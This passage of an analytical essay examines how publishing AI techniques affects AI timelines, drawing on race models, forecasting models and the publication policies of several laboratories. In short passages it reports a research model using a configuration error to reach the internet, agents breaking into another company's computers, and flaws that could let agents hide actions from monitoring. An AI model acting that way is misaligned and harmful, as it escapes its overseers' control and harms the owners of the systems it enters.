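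One laboratory's decision to publish has a weaker effect, because its rivals can still keep their own secrets, but it could still in theory reduce research. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which innovations that a philanthropist funds and gives away crowd out a disproportionate amount of commercial research, though only for some parameter values. Bostrom still thought that voluntary openness would probably speed progress, especially in theoretical work and in improvements to how firms make things. A training method is an improvement of that kind, while a free chatbot would compete directly with commercial products.

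He assumed that any money a laboratory lost by publishing would otherwise have gone to consumption that doesn't affect technology, but a leading AI company today would probably have spent it on chips and research. Customers who leave one laboratory mostly go to another, though, which also buys chips, so the industry loses less than the publisher does.

The available evidence doesn't show that disclosure greatly weakens the incentive to do research. American firms most affected by earlier patent publication raised their research spending, though they still had patent protection. After DeepSeek published R1's method and weights, large American companies increased their spending plans. These cases are weak evidence about what would happen if a rule made every AI developer publish everything. For one paper by one laboratory, the deduction for weaker incentives is probably close to zero.

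### Information about rivals

Disclosure also affects how hard developers race, because it shows them how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability x, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety costs it a unit of performance:

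performance = x − s

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if its rival wins safely. That middle payoff is lower the more hostile the two states are.

How much a lead helps depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, m. The probability that state 1 wins is

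1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

A state with a lead of half a unit wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6. Decisiveness is low when research depends heavily on luck, and high when developers know what more effort will achieve, such as when they are improving an existing technology.

The model compares a race in which states know only their own capability (private knowledge) with one in which they also know their rival's (public knowledge). Under public knowledge, states that learn they are far apart compete less, since the one behind has little chance of winning and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing, but states that learn they are close together cut back on safety to get ahead. In the high-hostility example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge makes disaster less likely when decisiveness is below 6 and more likely when it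 is above 6. A third version, in which states don't even know their own capability, is never more dangerous than private knowledge.

They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented the rush. But even after learning that it was ahead, the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so information alone doesn't always calm a race. Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, had the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 revealed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

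The model estimates the risk of disaster and doesn't include time. It bears on the arrival date only indirectly, since states that spend less on safety have higher performance and might finish sooner. The states also can't raise their capability by investing more, which is how AI companies usually respond to a rival's success.

Publishing a technique reveals who is ahead, but it also helps the follower catch up. The model is simple to solve when the stronger performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability. In that case, if losing to a rival is worth 0.1, a leader ahead by 0.9 units or more chooses full safety, while a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of one third. A publication that narrowed the lead from 0.9 to 0.3 would therefore raise the chance of disaster from zero to about two thirds and free resources for performance. By this reasoning, publishing how to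 build a system would be more likely to intensify a race, even if announcing what the system can do might calm it.

It is hard to tell whether AI development today is above or below the point where public knowledge becomes dangerous. Scaling laws make the returns to more computing power fairly predictable, which suggests high decisiveness. But several companies can profit from AI at once, so finishing slightly behind may hurt an AI company less than it hurts a state in the model. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, and they warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs. There is no good reason to subtract a particular number of days for calmer racing or add any for fiercer racing.

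Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a race between two countries in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other gives up one kind of technology in return. If the reward for being ahead is high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. A laboratory that publishes a technique openly can no longer trade it for restraint.

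### Regulation and pauses

Disclosure could also delay transformative AI by alarming people. Christiano expected information about what AI systems can do to influence policy more than investment. He argued that researchers who work with the models already have a good sense of what they can do, so publishing this mostly informs people outside the field. The companies pushing hardest were already short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would have a limited effect on them.

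Several developers held back in 2026. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Between the August announcement and the September incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories and for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

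The Straits Times reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the fixes.

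These pauses and calls followed incidents and findings about what AI systems could do, and none followed the publication of a capability technique. A company can report that its agents broke into another company's computers without explaining how it trained the agents, so a laboratory that wants to encourage caution doesn't need to publish its methods. The report that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth came closer to disclosing a technique, and it did cause alarm, but OpenAI attributed its September pause to the model's internet access, not its design.

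The pauses may not have depended on public disclosure. OpenAI could have stopped training after the September incident without telling anyone. Public reporting may have mattered more in July, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Amodei's appeal and Altman's reply came after both the attack and OpenAI's first pause had become public.

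The pauses were also short, totalling less than a month at one company. The summer pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of OpenAI's training. The September pause lasted at most 11 days, since OpenAI dated the incident to the 20th. Rivals could keep training, and OpenAI's own researchers could keep developing ideas to use once training resumed. Payback applies to delays as well as gains, and Christiano says he is similarly ambivalent about many kinds of pause. Even if every leading laboratory had stopped training for 11 days, a payback of one half would mean that transformative AI was delayed by only five or six days.

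A longer, industry-wide pause could outweigh the effect of a single publication. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper would bring transformative AI two weeks closer and that a six-month pause would delay it by 13 weeks after payback. The paper would have to raise the chance of such a pause by about 15 percentage points to leave the expected date unchanged. A frightening demonstration might conceivably do that, but an ordinary paper on training methods almost certainly would not.

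Publishing techniques could also make restraint harder to enforce. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to help governments see when and where to intervene, but openness about science and code to have the opposite effect, because it spreads development over more organisations and countries. A government can supervise three laboratories that know how to build a dangerous system more easily than thirty.

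## Putting the lag into a timeline forecast

The diffusion lag affects a timeline forecast in two ways. It changes how fast AI progresses, because a laboratory that learns of others' techniques sooner can build on them sooner. It also introduces error into the data, because forecasters extend trends in the models they can see, and the best models may be unreleased.

When laboratories become more secretive, progress may slow down or just become harder to see. Both make the forecast date later, but only a slowdown delays the arrival of transformative AI. If progress then seems to flatten, a forecaster has to work out which happened.

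### What forecasting models assume about sharing

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, puts a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of the others. This is the gap between companies' models, which can differ a lot from the lag in techniques.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the calculations behind that scenario and the model that replaced them. The forecasters estimated how long the last steps to superintelligence would take by guessing how long each step would take human researchers, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. Neither number depends explicitly on what competitors publish.

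The newer model starts from the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It adjusts the trend for growth in the leading project's computing power and workforce, for AI's help with research, and for ideas becoming harder to find. It has no separate input for techniques the project learns from rivals. In 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the capability level at which AI can take over all coding, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. They also allowed for a lag within one company, because a better technique has no effect until the company has trained a new model.

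Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE use the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI would need. According to AI Futures Project's summary, software progress in both models depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running automated workers. The summary mentions no setting for how quickly laboratories learn from each other. In a model with only these inputs, a user who expected more secrecy would have to lower the growth of software efficiency manually.

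Cunningham and colleagues also have no term for sharing. They need an estimate of the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year:

return to research = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

The efficiency figure covers the whole industry, and the effort figure combines staff growth at leading companies with growth in the world's supply of AI chips. But the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is then applied to a single company, Anthropic. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7.

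### What the omission implies

A model without a term for sharing assumes that sharing will continue as it did in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company's efficiency grows by 1.0 log units a year, of which 0.6 comes from its own research and 0.4 from other companies' techniques. A model that attributes all the growth to the company's own research fits the past equally well. If secrecy then halves the contribution from other companies' techniques to 0.2, efficiency will grow by 0.8 units a year, but the model will still predict 1.0. With compute adding 1.5 units a year, a goal 10 units away takes 4.35 years instead of the predicted 4.0, so the forecast is about four months too early.

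The omission also exaggerates what one company can achieve alone. If AI doubles the output of its own research, the model adds 1.0 units a year when the true gain is only 0.6. The same correction raises Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a single company:

0.15 ÷ 0.6 = 0.25

Each extra point would have to make the company's research 25% more productive, assuming its rivals' contribution stayed the same. If AI helps all the companies equally and they keep learning from each other, the threshold is still 15%. Whether the acceleration can sustain itself could therefore depend on how much the companies share.

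This correction is no more reliable than the calibration it is based on. Two of the paper's economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

### A model with transfer between laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does include sharing. He compares two effects of a small gain in AI capability. The gain makes later research more productive (g), but it also uses up some of the easier improvements, which makes later research less productive (σ). Their ratio is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

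R = g ÷ σ

If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, they fade.

With several laboratories, each one benefits from its own gains and from those of the others. Suppose there are three equal laboratories, and each has a ratio of 0.5 for its own gains and 0.3 for those of each rival. The reproduction number for the group is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, so gains grow across the group although no laboratory could sustain this alone. If secrecy cuts 0.3 to 0.2, the number falls to 0.9 and gains fade. (These numbers are invented. When laboratories differ, the group's number is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios.)

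A delay in passing on gains limits how fast they can grow, but it doesn't change whether R is above 1. The growth rate of gains can't exceed ln R divided by the delay, however fast research becomes. If R is 1.5, gains can grow at most about fivefold a year with a three-month delay, and at most 1.5-fold a year with a one-year delay.

Burtsev runs the model for three imagined worlds.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
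|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before gains help research (years) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Years until AGI | 10.4 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
| Further years until superintelligence | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem reaches AGI about eight months before the closed laboratories, with a fifth less research effort. Effort simply sets the speed in this model, so with equal effort and a delay of 0.4 years, the open ecosystem would reach AGI in 0.8 × 9.75 = 7.8 years, 2.6 years before the closed laboratories.

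The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the closed laboratories also benefit more from their own gains. Burtsev chose all the parameters for illustration. The delay covers both a laboratory's own development cycle and transfer between laboratories, so the table can't show the effect of a longer diffusion lag alone. The more useful result is that openness matters far more for the later milestone, because gains have longer to build on each other. The open ecosystem reaches superintelligence almost four years before the closed laboratories.

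### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that as companies kept their best techniques secret, the leading companies would diverge in capability and open-source developers would have a much harder time competing. Companies used to publish these techniques, which let newcomers and open-source projects keep up.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models has hardly widened since then. It averaged three months up to October 2025 and four months in the first five months of 2026. *AI 2027* came closer, with the best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026. (Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.)

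The leading companies haven't diverged much either, at least in the models they release. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best scores from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ranged from 155.1 to 159.4. The top score had risen by about 1.1 points a month since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the four companies were within about four months of each other.

A small gap in scores doesn't show that secrecy failed, because followers can train on the leaders' outputs without learning their techniques. The length of the lag also depends on what counts as catching up and when the count starts. OpenAI first showed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and Epoch scores it at 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July 2025, close enough that the difference could be noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still slightly below o3 in December 2025, and Moonshot's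 Kimi K2.5 was slightly above it in January 2026. Open models therefore took three months from o3's release to catch up if a near tie counts, and about nine months if it doesn't. Counting from the first demonstration adds four months.

Aschenbrenner's prediction looks wrong for public benchmark scores up to May 2026, but it could still be right about techniques or about models that companies keep to themselves.

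### How far the public record trails the frontier

In cases with some evidence of when a developer first had a working model, the public saw it about a month to a year later.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most recent case. OpenAI published a chart showing that its researchers' median spending on coding agents was about $150 to $165 a day in early July 2026, then rose steeply to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff gained access to Astra in late July, about five or six weeks before its release.

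| System | Earliest evidence | Public paper or release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Paper could have been ready in January 2020 | May 2020 | 4 months |
| Gopher | Finished in December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| o3 | Demonstration in December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Staff access in late July 2026 (a guess) | September 2026 | 5–6 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Results in September 2026 | Still unreleased in early October | At least 1 month |

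The mathematics model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts the model had produced. A forecaster could learn from them that OpenAI had a model better at mathematics than its public ones, but couldn't test that model on anything else.

Restricting a model's release also hides it only partly. Anthropic initially let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, but in April 2026 it published a system card, a detailed report on the model's abilities and risks. Forecasters could read the results, but anyone compiling benchmark scores from public access had to leave the model out. Mixing the two kinds of source can distort a calculation. For example, Cunningham and colleagues take a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in the system card and spread it over the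 16 points by which a public model, Opus 4.8, beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to get 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). If Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.8, the speed-up should be spread over more points, which makes the increase per point smaller.

For recent leading models, the public record trails the frontier by an estimated one to four months, or about one to four points on Epoch's index. This is a judgement based on a few cases. It could be too low, because OpenAI must have had Astra before it gave the model to its staff, and no list can include models that a company has never mentioned. The techniques in a model are also older than the model, by at least the length of the training run.

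### Constant and growing delays

A constant lag in the public record shifts the visible trend later without changing its slope. If the lag is growing, the visible trend is also too flat, so the forecast error increases with the distance to the goal.

Suppose the true frontier rises by one point a month, which is close to the recent pace, and the goal is 36 points away. The frontier will then reach the goal in 36 months. The public record trails by four months today, so the best visible model has 40 points to go. The forecaster estimates the slope from the last 18 months.

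| Delay over the last 18 months | Visible growth (points a month) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4 months | 1.00 | 40 months | 4 months late |
| Growing from 1 to 4 months | 0.83 | 48 months | 12 months late |
| Shrinking from 7 to 4 months | 1.17 | 34 months | 2 months early |

With a growing delay, four of the 12 months come from the hidden models and eight from the flatter slope. If the delay stays constant, subtracting it from the forecast date corrects the error. A forecast of when the public will have the system doesn't need this correction.

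The cases above don't show whether the delay is growing. Gopher's one-year delay is the longest, which suggests that companies have become quicker to release models since 2020. But the restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests that safety concerns may be making delays longer again. A forecaster should therefore check the trend against evidence from inside companies, such as staff productivity or spending on agents, which can change before a model is released.

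Secrecy about methods makes the growth of efficiency hard to measure too. Cunningham and colleagues list efficiency growth inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. The threefold figure they use covers only pre-training. Using the tenfold estimate for all stages of training instead changes their conclusion:

return to research = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1

The threshold then falls from 15% per point to about 7%, below the 9% they derive from the engineers' reports. Uncertainty about what happens inside laboratories can therefore determine the result. The comparison doesn't show that progress has begun to accelerate by itself, because the engineers probably overstated their speed-up and some of the tenfold growth may come from buying better data.

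### The effect of one disclosure

To estimate the effect of a single disclosure, a forecaster can multiply three inputs:

shift = d × p × (1 − c)

Here d is how much sooner others get the technique, p is the pass-through (the share of that time that becomes earlier progress at the frontier), and c is the payback. The values for d are Cottier's estimate of six months for GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind, and his interval of 1 to 18 months. The values for c are Christiano's guess of one half and his range of 0 to 0.9. The values for p are assumptions, because nobody has published an estimate.

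| | d (months) | p | c | Shift (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Central | 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| High | 18 | 0.6 | 0 | 10.8 |

In the central result, transformative AI arrives about 27 days sooner, and in the low result, about seven hours sooner. The low and high results are both unlikely, because each requires all three inputs to be extreme in the same direction. If each input independently has a 50% chance of its central value and a 25% chance of each of the others, each extreme result has a probability of 1 in 64. The average shift is then 1.3 months, which is larger than the central result because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones.

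These figures are for a disclosure as important as GPT-3's, including both the paper and the demonstrations that followed. For most techniques, d would be much smaller.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

| Input changed | Range of the input | Shift (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Time others gain | 1 to 18 months | 0.15 to 2.7 |
| Pass-through | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
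| Payback | 0.9 to 0 | 0.18 to 1.8 |

The time others gain has the widest effect in this table, but the pass-through most needs evidence. Cottier worked from interviews and models with known dates, and Christiano had worked on the systems he was discussing. The range for the pass-through has no such basis, and it could be zero if the leading laboratory would reach transformative AI first without using anything its rivals built.

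Even a pass-through of 0.3 is a strong assumption for a single technique. Others would have had the technique after six months anyway, so disclosing it has a lasting effect only if it speeds up other work during those months. A pass-through of 0.3 means frontier progress runs 30% faster for the full six months, which yields 1.8 months before payback. GPT-3 might have had that much effect, because it changed what several companies worked on. A method that only makes the next model cheaper probably wouldn't. With a pass-through of 0.1, the central shift falls to 0.3 months, or about nine days. The main exception is when transformative AI is so close that it arrives before others would have found the technique, in which case the technique's direct effect on their models also counts.

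In the earlier model of a lasting change in the lag, nine more months of lag delayed the goal by about two to six months, a pass-through of 0.2 to 0.6. Every technique in that model arrives later for as long as the longer lag lasts, so the model is of little use for estimating the effect of one technique.

AI companies could provide better evidence by recording, for each new model, which techniques came from their own research, from papers, from new staff or from rivals' products, and testing how much worse the model would be without each one. They could also record which projects they started because of someone else's result. If outside techniques supplied only 5% of the gains at the leading companies, a pass-through of 0.3 would be hard to defend.

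### Applying the shift to a forecast

In December 2025, a forecaster at AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do all of a leading company's coding by the middle of 2027 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2032. The probability rises by an average of eight percentage points a year between those dates. Moving the forecast 0.9 months earlier adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of arrival by a given date in that period.

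A shift of a few weeks is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. When the project replaced the *AI 2027* calculations, its median date for a similar milestone became about five years later. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it reached the milestone, and one more came from treating compute for experiments as a limit on research. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but updating it for faster growth in compute and algorithms brings the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Nobody could detect a shift of a few weeks by comparing such forecasts with what happens. A forecaster can still estimate the shift by running the same model with and without the disclosure, because most of the model's errors affect both dates in the same way.

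The direction of the adjustment depends on how much publishing the forecast already assumes. A trend fitted to the years when laboratories published most of their techniques already includes the effect of publishing, so the date stays the same if a laboratory publishes one more technique and moves later if it keeps the technique secret. If the forecast is based on recent, more secretive years, the date moves earlier if the laboratory publishes and stays the same if it doesn't.

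## Deciding whether to publish

Before publishing, few researchers estimate how much their work would shift the arrival date of transformative AI. Most organisations that worry about speeding up AI use a general rule instead, and each rule assumes something about timing, such as how soon rivals would catch up or how long an idea takes to become useful.

### Four publication policies

OpenAI's charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

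A staged release is useful if others need longer than the delay to build their own copy. In this case, two recent graduates released a full-sized replica in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The policy also did little to slow AI progress, because OpenAI withheld the weights and training code but described the method. By the last stage of the release, NVIDIA had also published Megatron-LM, its software for training such models. OpenAI now sells access to its best models and keeps most of the method private, partly for competitive reasons.

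The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of safe AI, adopted a much stricter rule in 2018. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced in its *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. He couldn't predict what MIRI's theoretical work would lead to. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the errors in a calculation without making anything faster, or probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

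MIRI's rule makes most sense if transformative AI is far away. Soares pointed out that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities. He thought this was plausible but didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was true. He expected secrecy to make it substantially harder to hire, raise money and get feedback. Delaying a release would also leave others less time to build on the result, and they might repeat the work in the meantime. But MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

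Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision to keep research private would be useful, if only because it would show what such a policy leads to. It has shown little so far, because although MIRI reported slow progress on its private research at the end of 2020, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy was the cause. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication, and it publishes work such as its 2025 estimate of how fast the cost of matching older models falls.

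Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety, wrote more detailed rules. Under its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), staff label each project secret (for named individuals), private (for certain groups) or public. Any new technical project that could conceivably improve capabilities starts out secret. The policy's examples of dangerous information include code, techniques and theories that make training faster, and even the fact that Conjecture uses or is interested in a published technique of this kind. Such news can have the same effect on rivals as a demonstration.

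Under Conjecture's policy, a private project can become public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Conjecture reviews the policy every quarter, but the policy sets no date for secrecy to end. If rivals find most techniques within a year, Conjecture will keep many of its secrets after secrecy has stopped being useful. The policy was still on the company's website in September 2025.

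Anthropic expected transformative AI sooner than MIRI had planned for. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that Anthropic also said it rarely published capability work, to avoid speeding up AI progress. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what such a model could do.

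Anthropic staff have since described a case-by-case process that weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the acceleration it might cause, with a formal review for difficult cases. But the company now sells some of the most capable models, so rivals can see what is possible even if the papers never appear. A strong model can also help its users do AI research, and rules about papers don't cover this kind of help. In June 2026 Futurism reported that new safeguards in Claude Fable 5 had frustrated AI researchers and that Anthropic quickly adjusted them.

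### The ten-to-one argument

Some safety researchers want their colleagues to go further than any of these organisations and stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. They argue that almost any insight into how AI works will help the many people building it more than the few trying to make it safe.

A critic of this view answered with a calculation. More than ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If the two groups are equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capability work would speed that work up by less than 10%. By contrast, the critic assumed that safety work would slow by 50% if safety researchers stopped publishing, though nobody has measured this effect.

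The two percentages affect different things, so they need a common measure. One option is the amount of safety work finished before transformative AI arrives. If publishing speeds AI up by a fraction x and silence slows safety work by a fraction h, publishing leads to more finished safety work when

1 ÷ (1 + x) > 1 − h

If publishing would speed up AI progress by 10%, it is the better choice when staying silent would slow safety work by more than about 9%. If silence would halve the pace of safety work, publishing is better unless it would at least double the speed of AI progress.

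Even 10% is far too high for ordinary safety papers, because it would be right only if safety researchers did nothing except improve capabilities. If 5% of their work were as useful for capabilities as the same amount of capability research, publishing it would speed up progress by 0.5%, which over ten years would bring transformative AI about 18 days closer. The true figure would be lower, since much of AI's progress comes from computing power, which extra researchers don't supply.

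The assumption of equal talent matters less than it seems. Safety researchers could well be better at machine learning than the average capability researcher, though probably not better than those at the leading companies. If they were twice as productive, the limit would rise from 10% to 20%, and silence would still be worthwhile only if it slowed safety work by less than about 17%. They would need to be ten times as productive for silence to break even if it halved the speed of safety work.

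The assumption that safety work yields ordinary ideas is harder to defend. RLHF began as safety research, and Habryka's estimates imply that it brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer, more than the 18 days given above for a whole decade of safety research. Christiano estimated a few days. The critic who made the ten-to-one argument also doubts the RLHF example, and thinks that safety-minded people have sped AI up mostly by working on capabilities directly.

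People who favour silence also object that safety research depends more than capability research on steps that must be done one after another. If so, an extra calendar day helps safety more than a day of work by extra staff. But silence slows this kind of research too, because a team can't take the next step until it learns the result of the last one.

### Withholding particular results

The calculation uses averages, but a few advances account for most of the measured gains in efficiency. Suppose, in an invented example, that safety researchers publish 2,000 papers. One brings transformative AI two months closer, and each of the others brings it ten minutes closer. Together, the others bring it about 14 days closer, so the exceptional paper accounts for four fifths of the total.

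That is an argument for reviewing papers before publication. If reviewers held back the 20 most worrying papers and had a 70% chance of catching the exceptional one, they would prevent more than half of the expected acceleration while delaying only 1% of safety papers. Stopping all publication would prevent the rest, but it would also hold back every safety paper.

Reviewers can easily recognise a paper that reports cheaper training. They would have more trouble recognising the kind of theory that worried MIRI, because its uses might not appear for years, or a technique that helps only at a scale the team can't afford to test.

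An untested idea in an essay is much less likely to speed anyone up than a large experiment showing that an obscure method works. Capability researchers already have more ideas than they can test, and they ignore most suggestions unless they come with convincing experiments or the support of someone they respect. Researchers who keep an untested idea secret may also overrate it, because nobody can tell them if it failed years ago.

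Withholding an important technique has little downside if others will inevitably discover it. If an idea will be essential for building AGI, capability researchers will find it anyway. A safety researcher who thought of it first can study its consequences privately and discuss them openly once someone else publishes it.

### Publishing what models can do

Measurements of what AI systems can do are a separate case, because they needn't reveal any method. In November 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced plans to fund benchmarks for language-model agents and other studies of what language models can do in practice (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*).

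Before requesting proposals for research on LLM capabilities, Ajeya Cotra checked whether other people in her field wanted to stop the funding (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*, Cotra 2023). She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied. She told them that she expected the research to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were larger. Her main question was whether the funding would be good or bad overall, ignoring other uses of the money, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected the research to speed up AI progress.

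| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Eleven of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Cotra chose the recipients herself and gave them her own view first, and her employer was a major funder of their field. But even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority of the recipients (25 of 47) would still have been in favour.

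Soares answered "No idea". He feared that tests of AI systems would create a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even if the tests worked, he saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits to capabilities, starting immediately.

Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much cutting-edge agent research the grants would fund. He thought funding a $5 million run that trained frontier models on a wide range of games would be bad, but funding fine-tuning runs that cost less than about $1 million would probably be good. His concern applies to many benchmarks, because a team often has to build a capable agent to find out what current models can do.

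Christiano had defended this kind of openness a few months earlier in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about what AI systems can do are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, because companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their own systems. Cotra's survey gives his view some support, although he was one of the respondents and he and Cotra are married.

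His ratio covers test results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. It doesn't cover training methods. Suppose a report on a model's abilities does 7 units of good and 1 unit of harm through acceleration. If adding the training recipe raised the good to 8 and the harm to 10, the report would do more harm than good. The developer should then publish the measurements without the recipe.

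### A safety paper with an efficiency gain

Sometimes the same experiment produces both a safety result and a capability technique. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that keeps a model's written reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of deception. The method also reduces the compute needed for training by 20%. The numbers in this example are invented.

The laboratory thinks its rivals would discover the saving on their own in eight months, or could use it two months after reading the paper. Publishing therefore gives it to them six months sooner. With the same compute, they could run 25% more experiments, which might help them find new techniques 12% faster. If techniques supply 40% of progress at the frontier, overall progress speeds up by about 5%. With a payback of 0.3, the formula for a single disclosure gives

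6 months × 0.05 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.2 months

or about six days. The payback is below Christiano's one half, which was a guess for agents.

The laboratory could compare the six days with the time the paper would save safety researchers. If 1,000 people work on AI safety and transformative AI arrives six days sooner, they lose 6,000 days of work, or about 16 years. The paper would make up for that if it saved 100 of them two months each, which is a lot for one paper but possible for a method that many teams need. The comparison leaves out any effect on the gap between laboratories, and someone who wants transformative AI sooner would count the six days as a benefit.

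The laboratory doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What speaks for it | Signs that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Everyone can check and use the safety method | Rivals adopt the saving at once and had no similar project under way |
| Publish in six months | Rivals get the saving no earlier than they would have found it | Safety teams spend the six months repeating the work, or rivals turn out to have had the saving already |
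| Share privately with other safety teams | The people who most need the method get it now | The saving appears at a company that wasn't told, or the teams can't use what they may not discuss |
| Publish the safety result without the recipe | The main finding reaches everyone | Nobody can reproduce it, or readers work out the saving from the reported costs |

With these numbers, leaving out the recipe is probably best if the safety result is still useful without it. Suppose the shorter paper saves other researchers 14 years of work instead of 16, and brings transformative AI only one day closer because readers learn little about the saving in training costs. Losing one day each, 1,000 people would lose less than three years of work in total. The laboratory would also have to leave out its training costs, since a careful reader could tell from them that the model was unusually cheap to train.

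If the method and the saving are inseparable, a delay makes more sense. Its benefit depends on the eight-month estimate. If rivals would have needed three years to find the saving themselves, the delayed paper still gives it to them far too early. Because a company that profits from a secret can always find a reason to keep it longer, the laboratory should set the publication date at the start and ask an outsider to approve any extension.

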